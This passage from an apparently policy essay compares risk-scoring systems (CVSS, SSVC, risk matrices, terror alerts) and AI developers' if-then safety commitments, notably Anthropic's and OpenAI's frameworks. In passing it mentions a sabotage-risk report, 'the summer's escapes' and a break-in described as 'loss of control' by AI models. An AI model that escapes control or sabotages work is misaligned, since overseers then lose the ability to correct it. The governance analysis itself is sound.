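The formula reduces 2,592 possible sets of answers to at most 101 scores, and the bands reduce those scores to five words, including None for a score of 0. Assessors also record the answers as a short string of letters, so a reader who disputes a rating of "High" can look up the answer that led to it. This is harder with an AI designation that rests on a committee's overall judgement.

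### The same flaw, scored twice

For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS in their work to score four flaws each. The participants disagreed most about scope. For each of the five flaws on which the researchers compared scope answers, about 60% chose "unchanged" and 40% "changed".

Changing only the scope answer can move a flaw into a different band. One flaw in a Cisco product scores 7.2 (High) with the official answers and 9.1 (Critical) with a different scope answer.

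Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. People often misquote the 68% as the chance that a single rating changes, but it is higher than 43% because each person rated two flaws. If each rating has a 43% chance of changing, the chance that at least one of two changes is 1 − 0.57², or 68%. Ratings went up 27 times and down 24 times, so people were inconsistent rather than generally stricter or more lenient.

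The study probably overstates the problem in everyday work. Wunder and colleagues chose types of flaw that experts had already called contentious, and two of the four in the second round were missing precautions that some participants did not consider flaws. Participants also had only a short description, while a working assessor usually knows the software. Even so, with a 43% rate of self-contradiction, assessments could be much more consistent.

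Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read them. On a question about what "availability" covers, 57% chose an answer that the documents rule out. Better-written questions may therefore help more than reducing the number of levels. CVSS version 4 drops the scope question and asks separately about harm to the flawed system and harm to other systems.

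One participant admitted choosing "physical contact" arbitrarily to force a Low score on a flaw that seemed minor. A company has a stronger reason to choose ratings to get the result it wants when a label is expensive. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example from the car industry, where engineers' hazard ratings determine how strict the development process must be. Moving a borderline hazard down one level, from D to C, can halve the development effort. Engineers may measure drivers' exposure to the hazard by how often it occurs or by how long it lasts, and switching between the two could change the level.

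### Vendors who score themselves

AI developers designate their own models, and software vendors increasingly score flaws in their own products. The US National Vulnerability Database used to be the main source of scores, but hundreds of vendors and other organisations can now issue them too. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared 44,180 flaws that both the database and another organisation had scored. For 73% of the organisations, the scoring of the median flaw differed from the database's on at least one of the eight answers.

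The database does not rescore every flaw, and the share falls to 48% if those it did not rescore are counted as agreement. Some organisations also contradicted themselves. Microsoft described two flaws in identical words but rated one Critical and the other Medium. Flaws described identically may still differ, so this is weaker evidence of error than a person changing their score for the same flaw.

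Zhang and colleagues asked the database's staff and several of the organisations why their scores differed. Some differences came from mistakes, but others were justified. An organisation's type also affected how often its scores diverged and in which direction. Prediction software trained on one source's scores could lose 40% of its accuracy on another's, possibly because it had learned how much risk the first source tolerated. The scores have become more consistent since 2025.

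All of these organisations use the same questions, formula and manual. AI developers share none of these, and no public database gives a second designation for each model. Disagreement between their labels is therefore likely to be worse and harder to notice.

### Two tests closer to AI

Assessors in two recent studies of AI systems agreed more often. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, eight people made 120 ratings of 25 threats, using a scoring method that adds AI-specific questions to CVSS. After practising on two examples, they answered the questions but did not calculate scores or choose bands. Their answers led to the same band as the original assessor's in 111 of the 120 cases (92.5%).

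The figure is encouraging, but it includes agreement by chance. If 90% of threats belonged in one band, two people guessing at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. The raters also worked from one team's description of the threats, whereas an AI safety team must first decide which evidence to collect.

In the second study, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and differed by more than one level only once. Most disagreements arose when documents described a control, such as automatic scanning for flaws, but there was no record that anything enforced it. After discussing such cases, the assessors gave the lower score.

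This scale had only four levels, yet its assessors differed on two in five controls. A one-level difference would hardly affect a general impression of a company's security, but it would matter a great deal if level 2 allowed the company to release a model and level 1 did not.

### Five minutes or several weeks

Extra detail takes little time to produce in CVSS. The median assessment in the survey took five minutes, and participants did about ten a week. However, an average of ten people were usually involved in an assessment.

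An extra AI label can take far more work, because each may need its own tests. For ChatGPT agent, outside experts spent 21 to 35 hours in total on just one part of the biology assessment. If assessors disagreed as often as they do in CVSS, a company would want a second team to repeat the assessment, which could nearly double the work. Companies should be much more reluctant to add domains or levels than to add information they already have, such as whether a designation is precautionary.

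### Labels that end in an action

A precise score may still leave a reader unsure what to do. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, applied four scoring systems to 600 security flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months in 2024. CVSS, one of the four, has about a hundred possible scores, but 198 of the flaws tied for places in its top 20. A security team with time to fix only 20 would have needed some other way to choose among them.

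The four systems agreed no more than expected by chance. Much of the disagreement is unsurprising because they measure different things. CVSS measures severity, for example, while another system estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. But a team that consulted all four would get four different lists of priorities. Only five flaws appeared near the top of every list.

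Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute of Carnegie Mellon University designed an alternative that has no number. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to the next branch. The version from CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity, asks about four things:

1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw? (No evidence, a public demonstration, active attacks)
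2. Would an attacker get partial or total control of the software?
3. Could an attacker automate the early steps of the attack?
4. How much would an attack affect the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being? (Low, medium, high)

The decision tree in CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* has 36 routes and four possible outcomes. "Act" means that senior leaders should get involved and staff should fix the flaw as soon as possible. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than usual. "Track" means fixing it on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. If attackers are already using a flaw that gives total control, can automate the attack, and could hit essential services, the outcome is "Act".

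Two organisations can answer the fourth question differently for the same flaw. A hospital and a games studio may run identical software, but an attack on the hospital could kill people. Koscinski and colleagues could not answer this question for every organisation, so they ran the tree three times, with the impact set to low, medium and high. At medium impact, the top three groups held 8, 13 and 37 flaws, which a team could plausibly work through in order. At low or high impact, more than half of the flaws fell into the top three groups that contained any flaws.

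People using a decision tree can still disagree about whether, say, an attacker could automate an attack, but not about whether a score of 8.8 is urgent. An AI designation with a fixed duty, such as High in OpenAI's framework, already resembles SSVC for the company's own engineers. For a hospital deciding whether to use the model, the same label works more like a CVSS score, because it rates the danger but isn't tied to any action the hospital should take.

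### Five colours of terrorism alert

In March 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a five-level terrorism alert scale for the whole public. OODA Loop, a security news site, lists the levels as green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe).

The color-coded terror alert level was yellow or orange for most of the decade, according to Government Technology's *The Color Code Warning System is Dead. Long Live NTAS!*. ASIS International's *Napolitano Announces New Terror Alert System, Acknowledges Public's Role in Preventing Attacks* (2011) reports that the level had not changed since 2006, although the government had introduced full-body scanners and stricter searches in response to threats. OpenAI's High label in cyber similarly stayed the same while the company strengthened its safeguards. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman,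 complained that when the terror alert level did rise, people rarely knew why, what to do, or for how long. The Sundial's *DHS replaces color-coded alert system* reports that an advisory council found the government had not clearly defined the criteria for each level.

In April 2011, the government replaced the colours with two levels, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that is also specific and about to happen. The bigger change was the information given with the level. According to the White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011), each alert summarises the threat, describes what the authorities are doing, recommends steps people can take, and has an end date.

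The government therefore reduced the number of levels and increased the amount of information. This suggests that readers handle detail better in a few sentences than in extra levels, though it is only one case and nobody tested the two systems side by side. Two levels also turned out to be too few. In December 2015, the Department of Homeland Security issued its first "bulletin", a third kind of notice, after concluding that the terrorist threat had entered a new phase.

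### How coarse labels put risks in the wrong order

Simple labels have drawbacks too, and the best-known critique of them concerns risk matrices. These are grids that rate hazards, for example as Low, Medium or High, by how often they happen and how bad they are. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give the same rating to very different risks, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

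Krisper works through one of Cox's examples, based on an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks get the top frequency rating, but a single ounce counts as negligible while 10 pounds counts as marginal or worse. The matrix therefore rates the first Medium and the second High. Over a week, the first machine leaks 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. The matrix could still be right if a single large spill were much harder to clean up, but only by luck, since it doesn't account for the totals.

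The errors are worst when the more frequent events are the less harmful ones. Suppose a two-by-two matrix divides probability and harm, each measured from 0 to 1, at 0.5. A hazard with a probability of 0.6 and harm of 0.15 is rated Medium because its probability is above the cut. One with a probability of 0.4 and harm of 0.35 is rated Low because both values are below it. The second hazard has the higher expected harm, 0.14 compared with 0.09, so the matrix ranks the two in the wrong order. Cox concluded that in such conditions a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

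AI risks probably fit this pattern, because minor frauds are common and engineered epidemics are so far hypothetical. Combining separate labels for capability and safeguards would also require a matrix. That matrix could rate a strong model with strong safeguards and a weaker model with weak safeguards both Medium, even if one led to twenty times as many successful misuses as the other, as in the invented figures used earlier.

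More rows and columns would reduce these errors only if assessors could place each risk in the right cell. Krisper would replace matrices with fully quantitative estimates, but for AI these can still be uncertain by a factor of thirty. He also notes that people tend to avoid the extreme grades on any graded scale, so adding a more extreme level can make them more willing to use the one below it. If AI safety teams do the same, a scale that ends at Critical may get fewer Critical ratings than it should.

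### Thirty-six labels

Suppose three developers each rate their best model in four domains, with separate labels for capability, safeguards and strength of evidence. A reader comparing the three models then faces 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 labels, instead of 12 with one label per domain. If each developer rates three models, the total is 108. If a developer offers both closed and open-weight releases, rating them separately would add more labels.

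With three grades for capability, three for safeguards and two for evidence, a domain can have 18 combinations, and a model with four domains can have 18⁴, or about 105,000. Nobody can attach a sensible duty to each one, so the developer or regulator would have to group them, as SSVC groups 36 routes into four actions.

Adding labels also makes disagreement more likely. If two teams agree on each label 92% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all 12 labels for a model only 37% of the time. With the 60% agreement found for security controls, they would almost never agree on all 12. Many of these differences would not change any decision, but a company's critics could nearly always find one to dispute.

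Most readers need only a few of the labels. A biosecurity official can ignore the cyber ones, and an engineer mainly needs to know which controls apply. The layered format of CVSS would suit them better than one long table. A developer could publish the action it has taken, then the level in each domain, and then the answers behind each level for anyone who wants to check how it was assigned.

### Common tiers

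Added detail does not make one developer's labels comparable with another's. OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds differently, so a reader cannot convert one company's label into the other's, even if both assessed their models perfectly.

In their Oxford memo, Caputo and colleagues argue for common tiers mainly because companies' "divergent and sometimes incompatible" approaches make it hard to compare how well different safeguards work, or to see how much each developer contributes to the total risk. They acknowledge that this variety has helped companies experiment.

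Most discussion of AI risk management concerns one company at a time, but society faces the combined risk from all of them. If five developers each kept the yearly chance of a catastrophe from their models at 1%, and the risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, even though each developer could truthfully report that it had met its own limit. A regulator could calculate this total only if all five used the same units and counted the same harms.

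Common tiers would also help when a model's risk changes without any change to the model. Caputo and colleagues point out that a newly discovered jailbreak can move an already released model into a higher tier. If the same jailbreak worked on several companies' models, a regulator could use the shared scale to see which ones now needed stronger protection.

They think the number of tiers and the boundaries between them should depend on how much risk society will tolerate, which governments and public debate, not companies, should settle. They would require wider safety buffers at higher tiers, and stronger evidence from anyone who wanted to narrow a buffer. That would probably make the most serious labels less sensitive to small disagreements between assessors, though more models would get a label higher than their risk warrants.

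The memo does not supply the tiers and says that a complete standard needs more work. Its example is a grid of probability against severity, the kind of matrix Cox criticised. Caputo and colleagues partly avoid the problem by requiring each category to correspond to quantitative measures. For risks that nobody can quantify, though, two companies could still apply the same word to different things.

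A shared scale would probably not be enough, since CVSS users work from the same definitions and still disagree. Before adopting common tiers, developers could test them as Wunder and colleagues tested CVSS. They could give several companies' safety teams the same file of evidence about one model, ask each team for a designation, and repeat this some months later. If the teams could not agree on whether the model was High, adding a level above or below High would be premature.

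## Clear if-then commitments against graded scores

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated point. For example, OpenAI's rules require it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. A score of 58 out of 100 doesn't commit a developer to any action, so critics of finer designations worry that companies will publish more detail and promise less. Companies have loosened their promises since 2024, but mostly by making the promised actions vaguer, which is possible with any number of risk levels.

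### Why promise in advance

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case for if-then commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his version, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay release or further development if they aren't ready. People who disagree about whether such a model is two years away or twenty can still agree on what to do if one is built. If none ever is, the commitment requires little beyond testing.

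A company also judges a delay more fairly before its model is finished. Afterwards, customers are waiting and a rival may be about to release its own model, so the arguments for going ahead look better than they did a year earlier.

With clear if-then commitments, safeguards teams know what to build. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for the protections its ASL-3 standard would need. It had four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a quick response to new jailbreaks. Seven months later, the company applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4.

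Outsiders can see when a company breaks a definite promise. The same October, Anthropic listed where it had fallen short of its first policy. Besides the late round of tests, it had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others. Anthropic thought the new tasks were better, and they may have been, but it had to explain the change only because the policy had named the original ones.

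### How a fixed line goes wrong

A company sets a threshold before it understands the danger well, so it may set it too low or too high. Anthropic's early threshold for autonomous replication would have triggered protections that the company later judged unnecessary. A threshold that is too high is worse, because the harm can happen without the company breaking its commitment.

Test results near a threshold are also ambiguous, and the developer gains from the ambiguity. Suppose a company promises extra protections for any model that solves at least 60% of a test's 150 independent tasks. A model with a true success rate of 62% should get them, but by chance it will score below 60% about 28% of the time. If the company runs the test three times on fresh tasks and reports the lowest score, that score will fall below 60% about five times in eight. The company could also lower the score less visibly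 by giving the model worse tools or testing an earlier version.

Under a single 60% threshold, a company has the same duties for a model that scores 59% as for one that scores 5%. Smaller steps reduce the incentive to stop just short of a threshold, because doing so avoids only one step's worth of added protections. They don't remove that incentive, and each additional step creates another threshold the company can stop just short of.

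### Anthropic gives up its fixed list

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the main test of whether a company keeps its if-then commitments as its models improve. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment.

Anthropic gave two main reasons, the first of which was competition. If one developer paused to build protections and the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

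The second was that nobody could say far in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which protections would then be needed. Anthropic had come to think fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and preferred to say what a developer should be able to argue. It had met this problem two weeks before the rewrite, when it struggled to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed a threshold for automated research. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 anyway, which was close to what crossing the threshold would have required.

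| | Policy of 2024–25 | Policy since February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards | To publish plans and risk assessments, and to delay in two described situations |
| Reports | Capability and Safeguards Reports on models that may need stronger protections | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |
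| Future protections | Safeguards required at each capability threshold | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals that "are not hard commitments" |
| Stricter standard | Binding on Anthropic | Recommended to the whole industry |

In a Risk Report, Anthropic describes the threats, the evidence about each model and the protections in place, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve.

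Anthropic's Roadmap includes goals such as attacking the company's own safeguards better than outside bug-hunters do, by January 2027. Anthropic reports whether it meets each goal, and says it will try not to weaken one just because it cannot reach it. By April 2026, it had met two. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. Launching a project is much easier than getting results from it, so outsiders should look at how demanding the goals are as well as how many the company has met.

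Competition is a better argument for a conditional promise than for a vague one. "We will stop at this point if our two nearest rivals do" is a fixed line, and it would not leave a careful company behind. The argument that companies know too little to set fixed lines is stronger, but mainly for dangers that nobody has studied closely. Anthropic had already worked out protections against its models helping with known biological weapons, and it still promises to keep those protections at least as strong.

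### What Anthropic can still break

Several of the remaining promises are easy to check. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, the company must publish a Risk Report at least every six months. At least 200 employees must see it unredacted, and an outside firm must review about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. If a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, and they must not have a financial interest in the company.

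Nearly all of these promises concern documents. An outsider can show that a report was late, but a timely report that describes a serious risk does not by itself stop a release. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, considers this an advantage because people write more candidly when nothing depends automatically on the result. That is plausible, but it also means that somebody else has to stop a dangerous release.

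Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it is about to have a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their protections before going on. It promises nothing for the case in which a close rival has weak protections, which Mowshowitz considers the most likely.

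That case may have arrived. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, but it could hardly claim to be alone, because OpenAI's models are about as capable. After the summer's escapes, it also lacked strong evidence that every rival had contained the risk. So neither promise to delay seems to apply. Anthropic still postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. The policy allowed this, since an April revision had made explicit that the company may pause whenever it sees fit, but nobody outside the company could have required it.

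The threshold has also changed. In February, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of 2018 to 2024 progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added that a model would not meet the threshold by doubling the rate of progress if the overall pace stayed the same as before. This could happen if progress without AI would have slowed to half its old pace and AI help doubled it again. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, and a steady pace is weak evidence of that. It also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

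In May, the threshold for novel weapons became harder to reach in one way, because the model now had to replace a specialist. It became easier to reach in another, because the required damage fell from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

### Who judges a strong argument

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong enough. He writes that, for an outsider, the point of the old safety levels was to bind Anthropic, so that it would either do something expensive or admit that it hadn't. He notes that the new policy has no gate a model must pass before release, and that a company can always convince itself its argument is good enough when the stakes are high. He also warns that Anthropic may lose the practical ability to pause if it no longer has to maintain that ability.

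SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, had already objected to the same tendency. It lowered Anthropic's rating after the October 2024 revision because the policy had moved from tests specified in advance towards qualitative descriptions. Anthropic had good reasons for dropping the fixed tests, but the change left outsiders with less to check.

Companies also tend to change these policies when a threshold is about to apply. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied ASL-3, it narrowed the standard so that its security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the filters and hardly at all from the few employees able to steal a model. The argument is reasonable, and a company learns most about whether a threshold is in the right place as it approaches it. But a reader can't tell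 whether a company changed its policy because of what it learned or because the change was convenient.

A slower procedure for changing commitments would help. Mowshowitz says he would take the word "commitment" seriously if a company could not change its commitments whenever it needed to. Anthropic's board must approve changes in consultation with the Trust, but the company may publish them on the day they take effect. Anthropic could give 90 days' notice of any change that weakens a promise, or apply the change only to models whose training has not yet begun. Changes that strengthen a promise could take effect immediately.

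### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI kept its fixed levels longer, and acted on them when it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Eleven days later, on 18 August 2026, it announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. Axios reports that most of the framework dates from 2023. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July, and outside organisations will take part in the revision.

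OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the start of December. It still used the old levels when it designated Astra Critical on 1 September, and later for the GPT-6.2 models. In its 28 September guidelines on safety cases for training, OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". That framework may be part of the rewrite or a separate document, so it is still unclear whether OpenAI will keep fixed levels.

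If OpenAI adds safety cases to its levels, it will have a clear "if" and a better-argued "then". If it replaces the levels with safety cases, it will be following Anthropic. The "then" is already weak in the existing framework, which sets no level of assurance for safeguards. For that reason, AI Lab Watch concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### What the law requires

Governments have mostly left the choice of levels to the companies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The thresholds can have several tiers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about compliance.

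Laws that turn a company's voluntary promises into duties give its lawyers a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic calls its Roadmap items "goals" to avoid breaking such laws. OpenAI keeps the framework it wrote for these laws separate from its stricter Preparedness Framework. The separation limits what a regulator can enforce, but without it OpenAI might not have written the stricter framework.

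The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about tiers. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define tiers for each systemic risk, or justify another test where tiers don't suit. Tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though signatories may add risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin because the model's capabilities may improve after the assessment, tests may have missed some capabilities, and safeguards may fail. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, they must act, for example by withholding the model.

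The code does not fix the number of tiers or the width of the margin, so a company could comply with three tiers or thirty. But it does require an unreached tier, which is harder to maintain on a short scale. Astra has reached OpenAI's top level in cyber, and the highest cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework closely follows that level's wording. OpenAI would therefore seem to need a fourth tier that describes something worse than Critical.

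Whatever scale is used to measure risk, enforcement needs a yes-or-no fact. To impose a fine, a regulator has to show that the company did something the rule forbids or failed to do something the rule requires. Speed limits work the same way. Speed is continuous, but a driver either exceeded the limit or didn't. The law can also set higher penalties for drivers who were further over the limit, as long as each penalty level starts at a stated speed.

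A commitment can be enforceable without a single threshold. Income tax rises smoothly with income, yet it is still clear whether a person has paid what they owed. The pairing of capability and safeguards described earlier works in the same way, because every value of capability has its own requirement, and an auditor can check whether the company met it. A rule becomes unenforceable when the company can decide afterwards what its score required.

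California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, suggests that prosecutors look for specific incidents. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". People may dispute that description, but they can check whether an incident happened without agreeing on a model's level.

### Three hybrids

A developer can attach fixed actions to points on a fine scale, so that monitoring begins at one score, identity checks at the next and outside testing at a third. This preserves the if-then commitment and makes each step easier to accept. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want a series of agreed limits on general capability. Those limits would form a scheme of this kind if someone specified the scores.

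The weakness of a numerical limit is that a company can improve the number without changing the danger. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so stay within a perplexity limit. They still think a concrete measure is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. They would accept a perplexity limit as part of a larger scheme, though they prefer other ways of slowing development.

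Alternatively, the developer can publish a continuous score and its margin of error beside one or two binding lines. Outsiders can then see how fast a model is approaching a line, and the commitment stays short enough to remember. Anthropic's threshold for automated research came close to this in the autumn of 2026, when one of METR's estimates of the speed-up was just below the line and the top of its range was well above it. But the policy does not say whether the best estimate or the top of the range counts, so the same figures can be used to argue that the line was crossed or that it wasn't. A binding line beside an uncertain score needs a rule for which figure counts, as a risk threshold does.

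An outside body could also decide when a model has crossed a line. Anthropic's policy says the best arrangement for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate. This would remove developers' conflict of interest and, unlike a fixed test, allow for judgement. Mowshowitz raises the serious difficulty that a government with an arbitrary veto over releases could use it as leverage for other purposes. A specialist body bound by published criteria would have less room to do so.

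The assessors now working inside OpenAI do not have the authority to declare a line crossed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms for Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms protect honest reporting fairly well. To serve as judges, the assessors would also need the authority to declare a line crossed, and OpenAI would have to promise in advance to act on their decision.

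### One borderline model under three rules

Suppose a company tests a new model on 150 independent hacking tasks and it solves 87, or 58%. The margin of error is about 8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 66%. The company might work under any of these rules:

| Rule | What the company must do at 58% | What an outsider could prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Two tiers.** At 60% or above, no release until testers have made 600 attacks on the filters without success | Nothing extra | That the score was really 60% or more, or that the company misreported the test |
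| **Fine steps.** From 40%, monitor all hacking requests; from 50%, also check the identity of people doing advanced work; from 60%, also the 600 attacks; from 70%, also release only to vetted organisations | Monitor requests and check identities | The same, and also that the monitoring or the identity checks are missing |
| **Discretion.** No release without a strong argument that the risk is acceptable | Write the argument | That there is no argument, or that it contains a false statement |

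Under the two-tier rule, the company may release the model with no special protection, even though it is probably within a few points of the threshold. Critics can call this reckless, but they can't say that the company broke its word. Under the finely stepped rule, two protections already apply, so critics can check whether the company has put both in place.

If the true rate were exactly 58%, an independent team repeating the test on 150 new tasks would still get 60% or more about one time in three. Under two tiers, a team that got this result would conclude that the model needed 600 attack tests, while the company would insist that it needed nothing. Under finer steps, they would disagree only about the attack tests. The company would also have less reason to dispute two percentage points if it had already built most of the protections.

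Under the discretionary rule, the company could argue that the model never completed a whole attack by itself, that its filters are good, and that a rival already sells something similar. A reviewer might find this unconvincing but be unable to show that the company broke the rule. Discretion has an advantage, though, if the staff notice that the model solved several of the hardest tasks and failed many easy ones through carelessness, because they could then treat it as more dangerous than its score suggests. Under either fixed rule, the company would have met its obligations without looking any further.

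A company can combine these approaches, for example by letting staff add protections beyond what the score requires but never remove any. Anthropic's 2025 policy did this for assessments.

Suppose more training raises the score to 63% a month later. Under both fixed rules, the company must have the 600 attacks done before it releases the new version, and an outsider who sees the score knows this. Under the discretionary rule, the company has to decide whether the five-point rise changes its argument, and it may well decide that it doesn't.

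The two-tier rule would work much better if it applied to the top of the range instead of the score itself. At 58%, with a range that reaches 66%, the company would have to run the 600 attacks immediately, and a critic could prove a breach from the published figures. The company could honestly avoid the duty only by shrinking its margin of error below 2 points, which would take about 2,300 tasks. Uncertainty would then count against the company, giving it a reason to test more thoroughly. It would also have to report every run, so that it could not publish only the lowest score.
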